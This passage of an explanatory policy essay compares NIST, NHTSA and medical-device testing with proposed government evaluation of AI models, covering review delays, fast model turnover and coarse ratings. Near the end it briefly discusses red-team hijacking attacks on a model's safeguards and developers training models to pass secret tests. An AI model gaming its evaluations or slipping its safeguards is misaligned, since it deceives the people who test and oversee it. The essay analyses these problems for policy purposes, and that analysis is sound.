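| Medical device approval | The law | Yes | Licensing, as in the proposed MONITOR Act |

Both sides weaken their case when they treat "government testing" as a single policy. The medical device studies are about approval, so they are evidence against licensing AI models, not against the center. NIST's success with encryption does not show that an approval system for AI would work.

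The center's voluntary tests are most like those for face recognition. But NIST publishes every developer's face recognition scores, while the center has largely stopped publishing about American models. Developers can still learn from the center's results, but buyers cannot use them to compare products.

The reports on Chinese models work more like crash ratings, because the center can choose a model and test it without the developer's help. But NHTSA rates American and foreign cars in the same way. It also has more power than the center because, according to ABC News, it sets national safety standards. AI models have no comparable federal minimum, so a public AI rating would have to improve safety without one.

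The reviews under Executive Order 14409 are harder to classify. They are voluntary on paper, but officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 and used export controls against Anthropic. Developers therefore face some of the uncertainty of an approval system without its published rules. Stern's work suggests that publishing what officials want to see would shorten the reviews. The order also puts the NSA in charge of a classified threshold, and foreign customers may suspect the agency of other motives, as they did with DES.

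### Where the comparisons fail

AI models change much faster than most of these products. The encryption method that NIST chose in 2000 is still in use, so a test of it stays relevant for decades. Face recognition software has changed at a pace closer to that of AI models. By 2018, at least 28 developers had programs that outperformed the best one from 2013. But a leading AI model can lose its place in a few months, so test results that take a year to publish would mostly describe products that customers no longer use.

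The speed of change also makes Rogers's age thresholds hard to apply. ChatGPT is only four years old, so general-purpose chatbots would fall far below the 30 years at which lighter rules for devices seemed safe. Because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, developers discover ordinary mistakes much faster than the makers of a rare implant do. But they can't rely on experience to learn about rare disasters, such as a successful biological attack, because the aim is to prevent even one.

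The older programs also tested products that had a narrow purpose. A face recognition result is either right or wrong, and an encryption method either protects the data or doesn't. A general-purpose model can write software, discuss a diagnosis and look for security flaws, and it may be excellent at one task and poor at another. An overall star rating would hide these differences. Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020), in *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, note that many rating organizations deliberately simplify their results, for example by awarding a badge instead of a precise score. A separate score for each use of an AI model would be more informative, and NIST has started to produce such scores in its AI Technology Evaluation.

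Nobody can test a general-purpose model completely. Unlike the concrete wall in a car crash test, attackers look for weak points. GLM-5.2 resisted every known hijacking attack that the center tried, but that is weak evidence that it would resist new ones. NIST faced the same problem with encryption and asked the world's experts to attack the candidate methods for about two years. AI developers could also invite more outsiders to attack their models, but with greater risk, because a model's safeguards may not stay secure once everyone knows how they work, while an encryption method can.

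Developers can also train a model for a particular test, much as carmakers can design a car for a crash at 35 miles per hour. Keeping the questions secret, as NIST does with its photographs, only partly prevents this, because developers who see their results after each round can gradually learn what the testers are looking for.
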